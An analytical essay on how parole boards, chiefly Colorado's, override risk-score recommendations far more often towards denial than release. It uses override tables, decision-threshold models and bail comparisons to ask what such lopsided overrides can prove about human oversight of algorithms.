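# When humans override risk scores in one direction: parole boards as a case of human oversight of algorithms

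## How parole boards use risk scores and why their overrides matter

Parole is the conditional release of a prisoner to serve the rest of a sentence in the community. In most American states, a parole board decides who gets it. Many boards look at a risk score, which uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a new offence or other failure after release. In some states, fixed rules then turn the score into a recommendation to release or deny. The board makes the final decision, and boards tend to override recommendations to release far more readily than recommendations to deny.

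### Discretionary parole

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Parole*, separates discretionary parole, which a board grants by its own decision, from mandatory parole, which follows from a statute. Under a discretionary system two dates matter. From the parole eligibility date, in the vocabulary of the bureau's *Terms and Definitions*, an agency such as a parole board may review the prisoner for release. On the mandatory release date the law obliges the prison to let the person out, whatever the board thinks. So the board controls how much of the time between those dates someone spends inside. (A prisoner serving fifteen years to life has an eligibility date and no guaranteed way out. A board can go on saying no until the prisoner dies.)

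Boards got this power from the indeterminate sentence, which sets a range instead of a fixed term. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) traces it to early twentieth-century reformers who wanted punishment to fit the individual offender. By 1970 every state had adopted it. The legislature set a maximum, the prisoner became eligible for parole after about a third of it, and the board decided when to release them. Most states have since reduced that discretion, and some have abolished their boards. But *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) still covers 35 states with discretionary parole. It is a survey for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns for fewer people in prison.

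Parole boards are small and political. State laws allow anywhere from three members (Alabama) to 21 (California), and in 34 of the 35 states the governor has a role in appointing them. Hearing procedures vary widely. In Colorado, one member typically interviews the applicant in person, by video or by phone, and a second member reviews the decision. If they disagree, they consult a third, and some cases go to the full board. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, members decide from the file without meeting the applicant.

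A parole hearing ends in a grant or a denial. Colorado calls a denial a "deferral" because the person will normally get another hearing, and the wait there is at most a year. Georgia's board can make an applicant wait up to eight years for another hearing, and California's up to fifteen, according to the second part of *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025). Grant rates in 2024 ranged from 4% in South Carolina to 76% in Wyoming, though the comparison is rough because states count hearings differently. In 2023, more than 210,000 people across 31 states were in prison past their parole eligibility year, according to *Key Findings* from the CSG Justice Center, a research body that serves state governments. That total includes people still waiting for a hearing or a required course, as well as people whom a board has denied.

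### From a score to a recommendation

A board member who reads a file, talks to the applicant and forms an impression is making what Harcourt calls a clinical prediction, which rests on an experienced person's judgment. Actuarial prediction, the method behind life insurance, uses records of a large group of past parolees to calculate how often people with a given set of facts failed on parole, then applies that rate to applicants with the same facts.

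The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the classic early parole risk score in 1928. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how he took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees, sorted them on 21 items such as type of offence and number of associates, and gave each man one point for every item on which his category had a lower violation rate than average. In Burgess's original table, 1.5% of the men with 16 or more points violated parole, against 76% of those with two to four. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* traces the first such tools to the belief that most crime came from people of inferior heredity.

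Those extremes make the method look more accurate than it is, because most applicants have middling scores, which predict little. Schuessler cites a check of 22 published tables, which found that using them cut prediction errors by only 16% on average compared with predicting the most common outcome for everyone. Tables also become outdated. Illinois men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, at every score level.

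Today's instruments work in basically the same way. After a 2011 law required New York's board to consider rehabilitation and risk, the board adopted COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS estimates the risk of violence and reoffending from facts such as age at conviction, education and re-entry plans. Since 2012, Colorado's board has used a guideline instrument that starts with the state's own actuarial scale and produces a recommendation.

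Colorado bases its parole recommendations on a matrix of risk and readiness, rather than recommending release for everyone who scores below a simple cutoff. *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions* (Ford, 2025), an official report by a state statistician, explains how the matrix works. An actuarial scale puts each applicant in one of five risk categories. The share of people who fail within five years of release ranges from 14.7% in the lowest category to 77.8% in the highest. The scale is fairly good at ranking people. If you pick at random one person who failed and one who did not, the one who failed has the higher score about three times in four. Other facts then raise or lower the applicant's risk level. A disciplinary conviction of the second-most-serious class in the past three months adds two levels, and being 60 or older subtracts two. The average of five items gives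 a readiness level, which reflects needs such as housing and drug treatment, progress in prison programmes, and the quality of the plan for life outside. The matrix gives a recommendation for each combination of risk and readiness.

| Risk level | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Release | Release | Deny |
| Medium | Release | Release | Deny |
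| High | Release | Deny | Deny |
| Very high | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The risk scale was derived from data, but a state commission decided as a matter of policy which cells of the matrix would recommend release. Ford states explicitly that the matrix design was not derived from empirical testing. The instrument also relies partly on the board member's judgment, since four of its thirteen items are ratings that the member enters personally, including whether the applicant seems manageable in the community. A member who rejects the recommendation may therefore be rejecting a result that her own ratings helped produce.

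Colorado law makes the recommendation advisory, and board members who depart from it need only record the reason. Ford adds that the state does not treat the recommendation as a standard for grading the board, so a decision that disagrees with the guideline is not necessarily wrong. New York's commissioners have similar discretion. The Vera Institute of Justice's *New York State Parole Release Rates* (2023) describes COMPAS as one of many factors they consider, along with the original crime, letters of support, and statements from victims and prosecutors.

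### Overrides and the two kinds of error

An override is a human decision that differs from the instrument's recommendation. A harsh override denies parole to someone the instrument recommends releasing, and a lenient override releases someone it recommends denying. Harsh overrides were much more common in Colorado's regular hearings in the year to June 2023. The board overrode 47.5% of release recommendations and 9.5% of denial recommendations.

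Two invented cases show what can go wrong in each direction.

Suppose a 61-year-old man has served twenty years for armed robbery. His risk score is very low and the recommendation is to release him, but the board denies parole because the robbery was brutal. Suppose also that he would not have failed if released. The board's decision is then a harsh override that produced an unneeded denial.

Suppose a 24-year-old woman has a very high risk level, and the recommendation is to deny parole. At the hearing she talks convincingly about her drug treatment and has a job waiting, so the board releases her. Eight months later the police arrest her for burglary. The board's decision was a lenient override that ended in a release failure, meaning that a released person committed a new offence or another counted violation.

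Overrides and errors don't have to line up like this. The man might have robbed someone within a week, in which case the harsh override prevented a crime. The woman might have kept the job. Errors also happen when the board does exactly as the instrument recommends. Take a hundred people from the lowest category of Colorado's risk scale. At the usual rate about 15 of them will fail within five years, so releasing all hundred means about 15 release failures, and denying all hundred means about 85 unneeded denials. In the highest category the same sums give about 78 failures if everyone goes home and about 22 unneeded denials if nobody does. (Colorado counts technical violations of parole as failures, along with arrests and felony filings, so 15 failures are not 15 new crimes.)

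No rule eliminates both kinds of error. Which rule to choose depends on how bad one thinks each kind is, and data on reoffending can't settle that.

### Two accounts of why boards override

On the error-correction account, overrides improve accuracy because humans catch what the algorithm misses. Board members have private information, meaning facts they see and the algorithm does not use. Ford lists several that Colorado's formula leaves out, including how much treatment a person has received and how they behaved under earlier supervision in the community. An applicant might also reveal at the hearing that he plans to take revenge on a witness. No item on the form covers that, but the board would be foolish to ignore it. Laqueur and Copus (2022) take this possibility seriously in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, a study of New York's board. If members deny people parole because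 of danger signs missing from the data, any score built from that data will make those people look safer than they are.

On the value-injection account, overrides bring in aims the score does not measure, such as punishment or protection from blame. A member can accept that the 61-year-old is harmless and still think twenty years too little for what he did. The law often encourages this reasoning. Wang found that all 35 states require boards to consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both, although the sentencing judge has already weighed them. Protection from blame is a less official aim. In *Parole 101*, an explainer for the Vera Institute, Dholakia (2025) argues that boards lean towards denial because a new crime by someone they released can embarrass the politician who appointed them. This argument from incentives is plausible, but Dholakia does not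 measure how many denials the fear explains.

Both accounts can be true of the same board, or even the same denial, but they predict different failure rates. Suppose a board denies a hundred people from a group that normally fails 15% of the time. If members spotted real danger, those people should fail at well above 15% once released, but if members were punishing them or protecting themselves, the rate should be about 15%. The comparison is imperfect because the people denied are released later, and older, than they would have been.

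Evidence for value injection would show only that an override did not improve the forecast. Whether the board should have been doing something other than forecasting depends on the purposes of parole, which people disagree about and state laws define vaguely.

### Why parole is a useful test of human oversight

Laws that require human oversight of AI systems rely on a person with the power to overrule the machine, but in most settings it is hard to find out what that person adds. Parole is easier to study. The board has real authority, since it is often the only body in the state that can grant parole and it does not have to follow the score. In places like Colorado, the recommendation is filed with the decision and the stated reason, so an outsider can count the disagreements and see which way they went. According to a court decision published by the New York State Unified Court System,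 New York requires the board to name the scale and give an individualized reason when a denial departs from a risk score.

Researchers can sometimes check the outcome too, even for people the board refused, because many of them leave prison anyway when their sentences end. Laqueur and Copus compared the later arrests of 6,784 such men with the predictions of their own risk model. Few settings allow this kind of check; a bank that turns down a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

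Someone judging an oversight scheme, for parole or for anything else, would want answers to these questions in roughly this order:

1. How often do the humans override the recommendation, and in which direction?
2. Could a lopsided count arise even if every override were sound?
3. What would have happened to the people whom the board kept in?
4. Do the overrides make the decisions more accurate?
5. What aims other than risk come in through them, and does the law allow those aims?
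6. Who takes the blame for a release failure, and does anyone answer for an unneeded denial?
7. When do overseers accept a machine's advice, and when do they resist it?
8. What changes if the law presumes release, or makes the board explain itself?
9. How much of this holds for people who oversee AI systems?
10. What design, and what kind of audit, would catch both kinds of error?

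## Counting overrides in each direction

The first question, how often humans override the instrument and in which direction, can be answered by counting. The analyst establishes what the instrument recommended in each case, then sorts the cases into a two-by-two table by recommendation and decision. A board can deny parole against advice only when the advice was to release, so the harsh override rate is the number of such denials divided by the number of release recommendations. The lenient override rate is the number of releases against advice divided by the number of denial recommendations.

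### Colorado's table for 2023

For fiscal year 2023, which ended in June 2023, Ford counted 3,553 regular hearings (the usual one-member kind) with a recommendation on record.

| | Instrument recommended release | Instrument recommended denial |
|---|---|---|
| Board released | 1,033 | 151 (lenient overrides) |
| Board denied | 934 (harsh overrides) | 1,435 |
| Total | 1,967 | 1,586 |

The harsh override rate is 934 ÷ 1,967, or 47.5%, and the lenient override rate is 151 ÷ 1,586, or 9.5%. The override asymmetry, the gap between the two, is 38 percentage points.

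Ford also divides both counts by all 3,553 decisions, which gives 26.3% and 4.2%. Those figures are correct, but they depend on how often the instrument recommends release as well as on how often the board overrides it. If the instrument recommended release for more people, the first figure would rise even if the board kept rejecting the same fraction of those recommendations. Someone who has just been denied parole might instead want to know how many denials went against a release recommendation, which was 934 of 2,369, or about four in ten.

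Ford's term for a harsh override is a "release departure", meaning a departure from a recommendation to release. It sounds like a release that goes against the recommendation, and anyone who reads it that way will get Colorado's result backwards. One passage also misprints the share of all decisions that were harsh overrides as 40.4%. The counts give 26.3%, and 40.4% is the share that were denials as recommended. The counts are therefore safer to use than the percentages in the text.

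### Where in the matrix the overrides fall

Ford's counts also give an override rate for each combination of risk and readiness.

| Risk level | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 18.5% harsh | 47.8% harsh | 74.0% harsh |
| Low | 23.9% harsh | 61.5% harsh | 4.0% lenient |
| Medium | 35.4% harsh | 67.1% harsh | 6.1% lenient |
| High | 26.6% harsh | 17.5% lenient | 4.1% lenient |
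| Very high | 38.3% lenient | 14.7% lenient | 2.4% lenient |

The board gives readiness much more weight than the matrix does. It released 26% of people with very low risk and low readiness, for whom the matrix recommends release, and 38% of people with very high risk and high readiness, for whom the matrix recommends denial.

Of the 934 harsh overrides, 325 (over a third) fall in one cell, for people with very low risk and low readiness. If the state commission that designed the matrix had marked that cell "deny", those 325 denials would count as agreement and the 114 releases in the same cell would count as lenient overrides. The harsh rate would fall to 39.9% and the lenient rate would rise to 13.1%, with no change in the board's decisions. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends partly on which recommendation the commission assigned to each cell.

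The asymmetry also appears in cases away from the line. Ford describes people with low or very low risk and medium or high readiness as "better candidates for release". The board denied 446 (37.7%) of these 1,183 people. It released 85 (8.3%) of the 1,025 people with high or very high risk and low or medium readiness.

### What counts as a denial, a release or a case

When a person's mandatory release date (MRD) is no more than 14 months away, the board can leave them in prison until then. Board members often call this a "release to MRD". Ford counts it as a denial because the board could have released the person sooner and chose not to. That seems right, but 378 of the 934 harsh overrides were of this kind, and they kept people in prison for extra months rather than years. The board also told Ford that an approaching date creates complex processing problems, which restricted it from releasing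 people early. Leaving these decisions out of both columns lowers the harsh rate to 35.0% and raises the lenient rate to 12.1%.

Harsh overrides are especially common in file reviews, where a member decides from the documents without meeting the applicant. In 655 file reviews with a recommendation, the harsh rate was 40.6% and the lenient rate 6.3%. Of the 215 harsh overrides, 181 left the person to wait for the mandatory date.

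The board can also "table" a release until the person finishes a course or finds somewhere to live, and if that doesn't happen, the release becomes a denial. Since fiscal 2017, at the board's request, Ford has counted releases still pending at the end of the year as releases. The table therefore records what the board intended, and some of the 1,184 people in its top row may have stayed in prison.

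Colorado uses separate guidelines for people it classes as sex offenders, and its instrument makes no recommendation for them, so the board's decisions in these cases can't count as overrides. The 2023 comparison therefore excludes 1,047 decisions, and the board denied parole in 77.6% of them.

A member can also remove a case from the count with the "bypass" option, which the board requested for its hearing software in April 2017. When a member uses it, the software skips the instrument, shows no recommendation and stores no data from it. Such an option weakens any system that counts overrides, because a member who expected to disagree with the instrument could bypass it first, and the disagreement would never be recorded.

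In 2023 the bypass made little difference. It removed 97 regular hearings that would otherwise have had a recommendation, and the board denied 83 of those people and released 14. If all 83 denials had gone against release recommendations, the harsh rate would have been 49.6%. If all 14 releases had gone against denial recommendations, the lenient rate would have been 10.3%. (The board had abolished the bypass for file reviews in August 2019. Of the 97 cases in 2023, 86 were file reviews.)

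### Full-board reviews reverse the pattern

The asymmetry in overrides reverses when the full board reviews a case. A member may refer a case from a regular hearing to the full board for any reason, and must do so if the crime involved violence. At least four members then have to agree on the decision, and they don't interview the applicant.

| Fiscal 2023 | Release recommendations | Harsh overrides | Denial recommendations | Lenient overrides |
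|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular hearings | 1,967 | 934 (47.5%) | 1,586 | 151 (9.5%) |
| Full-board reviews | 1,163 | 325 (27.9%) | 205 | 89 (43.4%) |
| Both | 3,130 | 1,259 (40.2%) | 1,791 | 240 (13.4%) |

The full board's decisions also show why the denominators matter. It made 325 harsh overrides out of 1,163 chances (28%) and 89 lenient ones out of 205 (43%), so it made lenient overrides at a higher rate even though it made fewer of them.

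The full board sees different applicants from those in regular hearings, so its decisions don't show that members become more generous when they meet as a group. In full-board reviews, 59% of applicants had high readiness, compared with 23% in regular hearings. Ford says that for sex offences, a single member denies the people who seem unsuitable, and only the rest go to the full board. If members treat violent crimes in a similar way, many of the denials stay in the regular hearings while the promising cases move on. The regular-hearing figures would then make the board look harsher than it is overall, and the full-board figures would make it look more generous.

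The pooled row is the fairer summary of the board as a whole, provided that it counts each referred case only once, which it appears to do. For the sex-offence cases, Ford's total of 1,047 consists of 20 releases and 681 denials at regular hearings, plus 346 cases referred to the full board. A referred case therefore appears only under the full board, and Ford builds the other totals in the same way. Pooling lowers the ratio of the harsh rate to the lenient rate from five to three.

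### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Official summaries often report only the share of decisions that agreed with the recommendation. In Colorado's regular hearings, that share has barely changed in eleven years.

| Fiscal year | Agreement | Instrument recommended release | Board released | Harsh rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 69.3% | 53.6% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 17.6% |
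| 2014 | 72.6% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 45.1% | 9.9% |
| 2015 | 72.6% | 51.5% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 8.7% |
| 2016 | 72.2% | 53.7% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 10.7% |
| 2017 | 73.6% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| 2018 | 73.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| 2019 | 73.3% | 52.2% | 49.6% | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| 2020 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 21.6% | 31.9% |
| 2021 | 70.3% | 57.1% | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| 2022 | 70.6% | 54.2% | 39.3% | 40.8% | 15.8% |
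| 2023 | 69.5% | 55.4% | 33.3% | 47.5% | 9.5% |

Agreement stayed between 69% and 74% while the share of applicants the board released rose from 32% to 57% and then fell to 33%, so someone who tracked only agreement would have seen little change.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the instrument recommends release, *h* the harsh rate and *l* the lenient rate. Harsh overrides make up *p × h* of all decisions, and lenient overrides make up *(1 − p) × l*.

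- Agreement = 1 − [*p × h* + (1 − *p*) × *l*]
- Share released = *p* − *p × h* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

Agreement depends on the total number of overrides, while the difference between lenient and harsh ones affects the share of people released. If harsh overrides fall and lenient ones rise by the same number, agreement doesn't change but more people are released. This is roughly what happened in Colorado between 2017 and 2020.

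In 2021, the board released slightly fewer people than the instrument recommended, even though the lenient rate was higher than the harsh rate. This happened because 57% of recommendations were for release, so the harsh rate applied to more people.

### The year the asymmetry disappeared

In the original edition for fiscal 2020, Ford counted 5,007 regular hearings. (The later series has 5,001, after a reselection of the cases, so its rates differ by a fraction of a point.)

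| Fiscal 2020 | Instrument recommended release | Instrument recommended denial |
|---|---|---|
| Board released | 2,076 | 747 (lenient overrides) |
| Board denied | 574 (harsh overrides) | 1,610 |
| Total | 2,650 | 2,357 |

The harsh rate was 21.7% and the lenient rate 31.7%. The board released 2,823 people, 173 more than the instrument recommended. With that year's full-board reviews included, the harsh rate was 20.5% and the lenient rate 37.1%. Over three years, the same board, using the same matrix, went from leaning towards release to leaning heavily towards denial.

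The parole rules and the board itself had changed before 2020. A law that took effect in August 2017 let the board decide some low-risk cases from the file. From August 2018, denying parole to someone who had completed a community corrections programme required a majority of the full board. In May 2019 the legislature extended that requirement to people rated low or very low risk who had an approved parole plan and a release recommendation, which made it harder for the board to override their low scores by denying parole. Another law that month expanded the board from seven members to nine. In March 2020 the governor declared an emergency because of the pandemic, and a later order temporarily loosened the criteria for some medical releases.

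The pandemic came too late to explain most of the shift. By fiscal 2019, which ended in June 2019, the harsh rate had already dropped to 28.0% and the lenient rate had climbed to 25.2%. In fiscal 2020 the board linked 508 releases to COVID-19, a tenth of the 5,077 it granted across all types of case. Ford attributes the rise in releases after 2017 to the board's effort to find more suitable candidates as the state tried to manage its prison population, with COVID-19 adding to it later. That explanation fits the timing better than the pandemic alone. The figures don't show how much of the shift came from the laws, the new members or pressure on the board to free up prison beds.

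The old pattern returned quickly. For fiscal 2022, Ford counted 723 harsh overrides among 1,771 release recommendations (40.8%) and 237 lenient ones among 1,498 denial recommendations (15.8%). A year later, the gap between the two rates was wider than at any time since the series began.

Ford offers two possible reasons, a different prison population after the pandemic and the end of temporary release practices. The second has some support, because COVID-related releases fell to seven in fiscal 2023. As for the first reason, if applicants had become riskier or less prepared in ways the instrument measures, it should have recommended release less often, but the share it recommended for release rose slightly, from 52.9% in 2020 to 55.4% in 2023. The board also released a smaller share of people in all fifteen cells of the matrix. Among those with low risk and medium readiness, for instance,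 the share dropped from 78.0% to 38.5%. The board had become much stricter with people who were similar on the factors the matrix captures, though they may have differed in other ways.

The legislature had not undone its reforms either, and the full-board requirements of 2018 and 2019 still applied in 2023. They may have prevented some denials, but they did not keep the harsh rate down.

The 2023 rates may not describe the board today. The board still uses the instrument, according to its annual report for fiscal 2025 (Colorado State Board of Parole, 2025), but releases may have picked up again. The Center Square's *Colorado releasing more prisoners on discretionary parole* describes a rise, citing a presentation by legislative staff with data up to fiscal 2024. A rise could come from fewer harsh overrides, more lenient overrides or more applicants, and finding out which would require a new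 two-by-two table.

### Bail judges who lean the other way

Overrides outside parole can also lean the opposite way from Colorado's. Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In a large mid-Atlantic city, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations. These rates don't show whether the overrides were accurate. The override asymmetry is 42 points towards leniency, compared with 38 points towards harshness in Colorado's regular hearings in 2023.

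The direction of overrides can be compared between the two places, but their rates hardly can. Parole applicants are serving sentences while bail defendants are awaiting trial, and each guideline has its own threshold for recommending detention. If a city lowered its threshold so that the instrument recommended detention in more medium-risk cases, the same judges making the same decisions would probably have a higher lenient rate.

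## What a one-directional pattern can and cannot prove

Colorado's lopsided override counts alone can't show that the board was frightened, vindictive or bad at judging risk, because a board that judges risk perfectly can produce the same pattern. A simple model of the decision shows how.

### The release threshold

Suppose a board member thinks an applicant has a probability *p* of failing if released. A member who wants the lowest expected cost releases him when

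*p* × (cost of a release failure) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of an unneeded denial)

The two sides are equal at the release threshold, *p\**:

*p\** = cost of denial / (cost of denial + cost of failure)

If a failure after release is k times as bad as an unneeded denial, the risk threshold for denying release is 1 / (1 + k). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 33% if a failure is twice as bad, 20% if it is four times as bad, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses this formula for a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial.

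A board member's threshold depends only on the ratio of how bad they think a failure is to how bad they think a denial is. A member who thinks failures are catastrophic and denials are serious can have the same threshold as one who thinks failures are bad and denials are trivial. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the general point that a two-by-two table of costs affects decisions only through the threshold it implies. So even if an outsider could work out a board's threshold, they still wouldn't know how much the board cares about either error.

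Any threshold below 50% means denying some people who would probably succeed. A member with a threshold of 20% denies everyone whose risk is 25%, and three quarters of those denials are unneeded. She has accepted three unneeded denials to prevent one failure, so they are not a miscalculation.

People disagree widely about the right ratio. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. By those values, even a short unneeded detention does serious harm, so the threshold for detention should be high.

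Stevenson and Mayson also count the harm of jail to everyone detained, including those who would have committed a crime. The formula above leaves out the harm to people who would have committed one. If prison harms everyone held there, the threshold becomes the harm of denial divided by the harm of failure. When a failure is twice as harmful as a denial, that gives 50% instead of 33%. Their argument for counting everyone's suffering in full rests on the ban on punishment before trial, which doesn't protect people already serving a sentence. Someone who thinks prisoners deserve part of what they suffer will want to deny parole at a lower level of risk.

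### Adding blame to the formula

A release failure may also cost the board member something personally, such as bad press or her seat on the board. If an unneeded denial brings no such penalty, the blame goes only into the bottom of the fraction:

*p\** = cost of denial / (cost of denial + cost of failure + blame)

Take a member for whom an unneeded denial costs 1 and a release failure costs 2.

| Blame for each failure | Release threshold |
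|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 17 | 5% |

With blame of 2, she has the same 20% threshold as a colleague who doesn't fear blame but thinks failures are four times as bad as unneeded denials. If they judge risk in the same way, they will make the same decision in every case, and nobody could tell from those decisions which of them was protecting herself.

McLaughlin and Spiess model a narrower kind of blame, which applies only when the decision-maker goes against the algorithm and turns out to be wrong. A judge faces an extra penalty if she releases someone the algorithm recommended jailing and that person commits a crime. This lowers her threshold for jailing people with that recommendation, but not for anyone else. She may also face a penalty for unnecessarily jailing someone the algorithm recommended releasing, which raises her threshold for jailing people in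 that group. Both penalties push her towards agreeing with the algorithm.

That kind of blame could help explain why Colorado's lenient overrides are rare, but not why the harsh ones are common. If members mainly feared being caught disagreeing with the instrument, they would also accept its recommendations to release. Blame could produce hundreds of harsh overrides only if members were blamed for release failures even when the instrument had recommended release.

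### Four ways to reach the same denial

Suppose a guideline recommends release for anyone with a risk of 33% or less, and an applicant has a score of 25%. Each of these members denies him:

- One thinks a failure is four times as bad as an unneeded denial, so her threshold is 20%.
- Another agrees with the guideline's two-to-one ratio but fears blame worth 2, which also gives a threshold of 20%.
- A third has no quarrel with the 33% threshold. At the hearing the applicant talks about getting even with a witness, and she raises her estimate of his risk to 45%.
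- The last accepts both the threshold and the 25% estimate, but thinks he has served too little time for what he did. Without punishment, the expected cost is 0.5 for releasing him (25% of 2) and 0.75 for denying him (75% of 1). If releasing him too early counts as a wrong worth more than 0.25, she denies him.

Each of the four denials counts as one harsh override in the table. If the members apply the same reasoning to everyone, the table will show a one-directional pattern.

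Private information seems the least likely of these causes to run in one direction, since a hearing can reveal good news as well as bad. But sometimes the channel itself carries mostly bad news. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a bail system in which pretrial officers can suggest departing from the algorithm. The officers did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always in favour of detention. (This is the city where the judges themselves lean towards release, so bad news in the file doesn't guarantee harsh decisions.)

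Overrides can all go in one direction even when new information raises and lowers risk equally often. Suppose the guideline recommends releasing 400 applicants with a score of 28% and denying 400 with a score of 60%. At the hearings, the board member learns something that correctly raises the risk by ten points for half of each group and lowers it by ten points for the other half. Half of the first group now have a risk of 38%, which is above the guideline's cutoff, so she denies them. Everyone in the second group is now at 50% or 70%, so she denies them all, as recommended. Her harsh override rate is 50% and her lenient rate is zero, yet every override is correct by the guideline's own standard.

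The pattern is lopsided because one group is close to the cutoff and the other is far above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a related problem that statisticians call infra-marginality, in which two groups with different spreads of risk will show different error rates even when an algorithm judges every individual's risk correctly.

Borderline cases probably don't explain all of Colorado's asymmetry, because the board also denied many of Ford's "better candidates for release", including people well inside the release zone. Only large differences in hidden risk or one of the other causes would explain denials that far from the cutoff.

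### The guideline's cutoff is a choice too

An override is a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable as much as about how risky the person is, and somebody chose the guideline's limit. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call the step from prediction to recommendation a normative policy judgment and add that the people who build the algorithm sometimes make that judgment alone.

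People who set a cutoff for a risk score may not notice that they are also deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) describes a widespread habit of using a 50% cutoff, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight whether or not anyone believes they are equally serious. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposes that, for bail, policymakers first state how serious each error is and analysts then derive the recommendation. Colorado's commission chose the cells of its matrix directly, so the state never published a relative weighting of the two errors that the board could accept or dispute.

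A new tool and new cutoffs can change recommendations substantially, as they did in New York City. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped build the bail tool that the city introduced in November 2019, the old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, while the new one did so for about 84% of both. The city set the new cutoffs by estimating how many more people it could release without more of them missing court.

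Now imagine a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants before and after the change. If the old tool recommended release for 40 of them, at least 30 of her releases were lenient overrides. Under the new tool, with 84 recommendations to release, at least 14 of her detentions are harsh overrides. Her record has gone from lenient to harsh without any change in how many people she releases. (The new tool also ranks defendants better than the old one, so the cutoff isn't the only thing that moved.)

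### Comparing human and algorithm at the same release rate

A stricter threshold reduces the number of people a board releases without changing how they rank by risk. If a board accepts the guideline's ranking and only wants fewer releases, it will release the lowest-risk people and stop sooner than the guideline recommends, so it will never make a lenient override.

In 2023, Colorado's parole board released very-high-risk applicants with high readiness more often than very-low-risk applicants with low readiness, the reverse of what the matrix recommends. Differences in strictness among members couldn't produce this result if they all followed the matrix's order and heard similar cases. So the counts prove that members ranked applicants differently from the matrix, but not whether their ranking was better.

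Angelova and colleagues devised a test for that. Take the share of people a judge releases, and let the algorithm release the same share, starting with the lowest scores. Then compare the failure rates among the people each would release:

Δ = *M*(human) − *M*(algorithm)

*M* is the percentage of released people who fail, and Δ is the human's *M* minus the algorithm's when both release the same number of people. A positive Δ means that the human's choices led to more failures, and a negative Δ means fewer. A human who differs from the algorithm only in preferring fewer releases scores zero, because both pick the same people when the number of releases is fixed. The algorithm's *M* includes people whom the human did not release, so researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved.

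The test doesn't require knowing the judge's threshold or how anyone weighs the harms of detention against those of release. It also doesn't assess whether the release rate is right. A judge who detains nearly everyone can score zero on it as long as the few people she releases have the lowest risk scores.

Uniform blame doesn't affect Δ either, because it lowers the threshold equally for everyone. But a new crime by a notorious prisoner probably brings more blame than one by an unknown prisoner. If the blame is 2 for an unknown prisoner and 17 for a notorious one, the thresholds in the earlier example are 20% and 5%. The member will then deny a notorious man whose risk is 10% and release an unknown man whose risk is 18%. Decisions like these raise her failure rate above the algorithm's, even if she estimates every risk correctly.

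### Two boards with identical override counts

In a hypothetical state, 1,000 people apply for parole. The algorithm puts 300 of them at 10% risk, 300 at 30% and 400 at 60%, and these estimates are right on average. The guideline recommends releasing the 600 in the two lower-risk groups and denying the rest.

Board A is cautious but accurate. It releases the 300 people with 10% risk and nobody else. Board B is equally cautious, but it denies release to people whose crimes it finds especially repugnant, and in this state repugnance is unrelated to risk. It releases half of the 10% group and half of the 30% group.

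| | Following the guideline | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Harsh override rate | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient override rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Release failures | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Failure rate among those released | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Unneeded denials | 160 | 370 | 400 |
| Δ at the same release rate | 0 | 0 | +10 points |

The two boards would look the same in an audit that only counted overrides. But Board B has twice as many release failures as Board A and 30 more unneeded denials, so it does worse no matter how one weighs the two errors.

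Whether either board improves on the guideline depends on how much worse a failure is than an unneeded denial. Board A prevents 90 of the guideline's failures but adds 210 unneeded denials, so it does better than the guideline if a failure is more than about 2.3 times as bad. Board B prevents 60 failures and adds 240 unneeded denials, so it does better if a failure is more than four times as bad. In that case, Board B beats a more accurate guideline, despite choosing poorly among the people it could release, because its threshold for release is closer to the right one.

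The result also depends on how errors are weighted when the decisions come from real judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges deciding alone with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, deciding alone. With missed court dates as the outcome, the judges did better when a false alarm about a defendant was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed failure.

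Suppose a third board also releases 300 people, all from the guideline's 600, but learns enough at hearings to have only 15 failures. Its Δ is −5 points, so its private information is real. But it also makes 355 unneeded denials. A legislature that thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad would still prefer the guideline, which makes 280 errors in total, compared with the board's 370.

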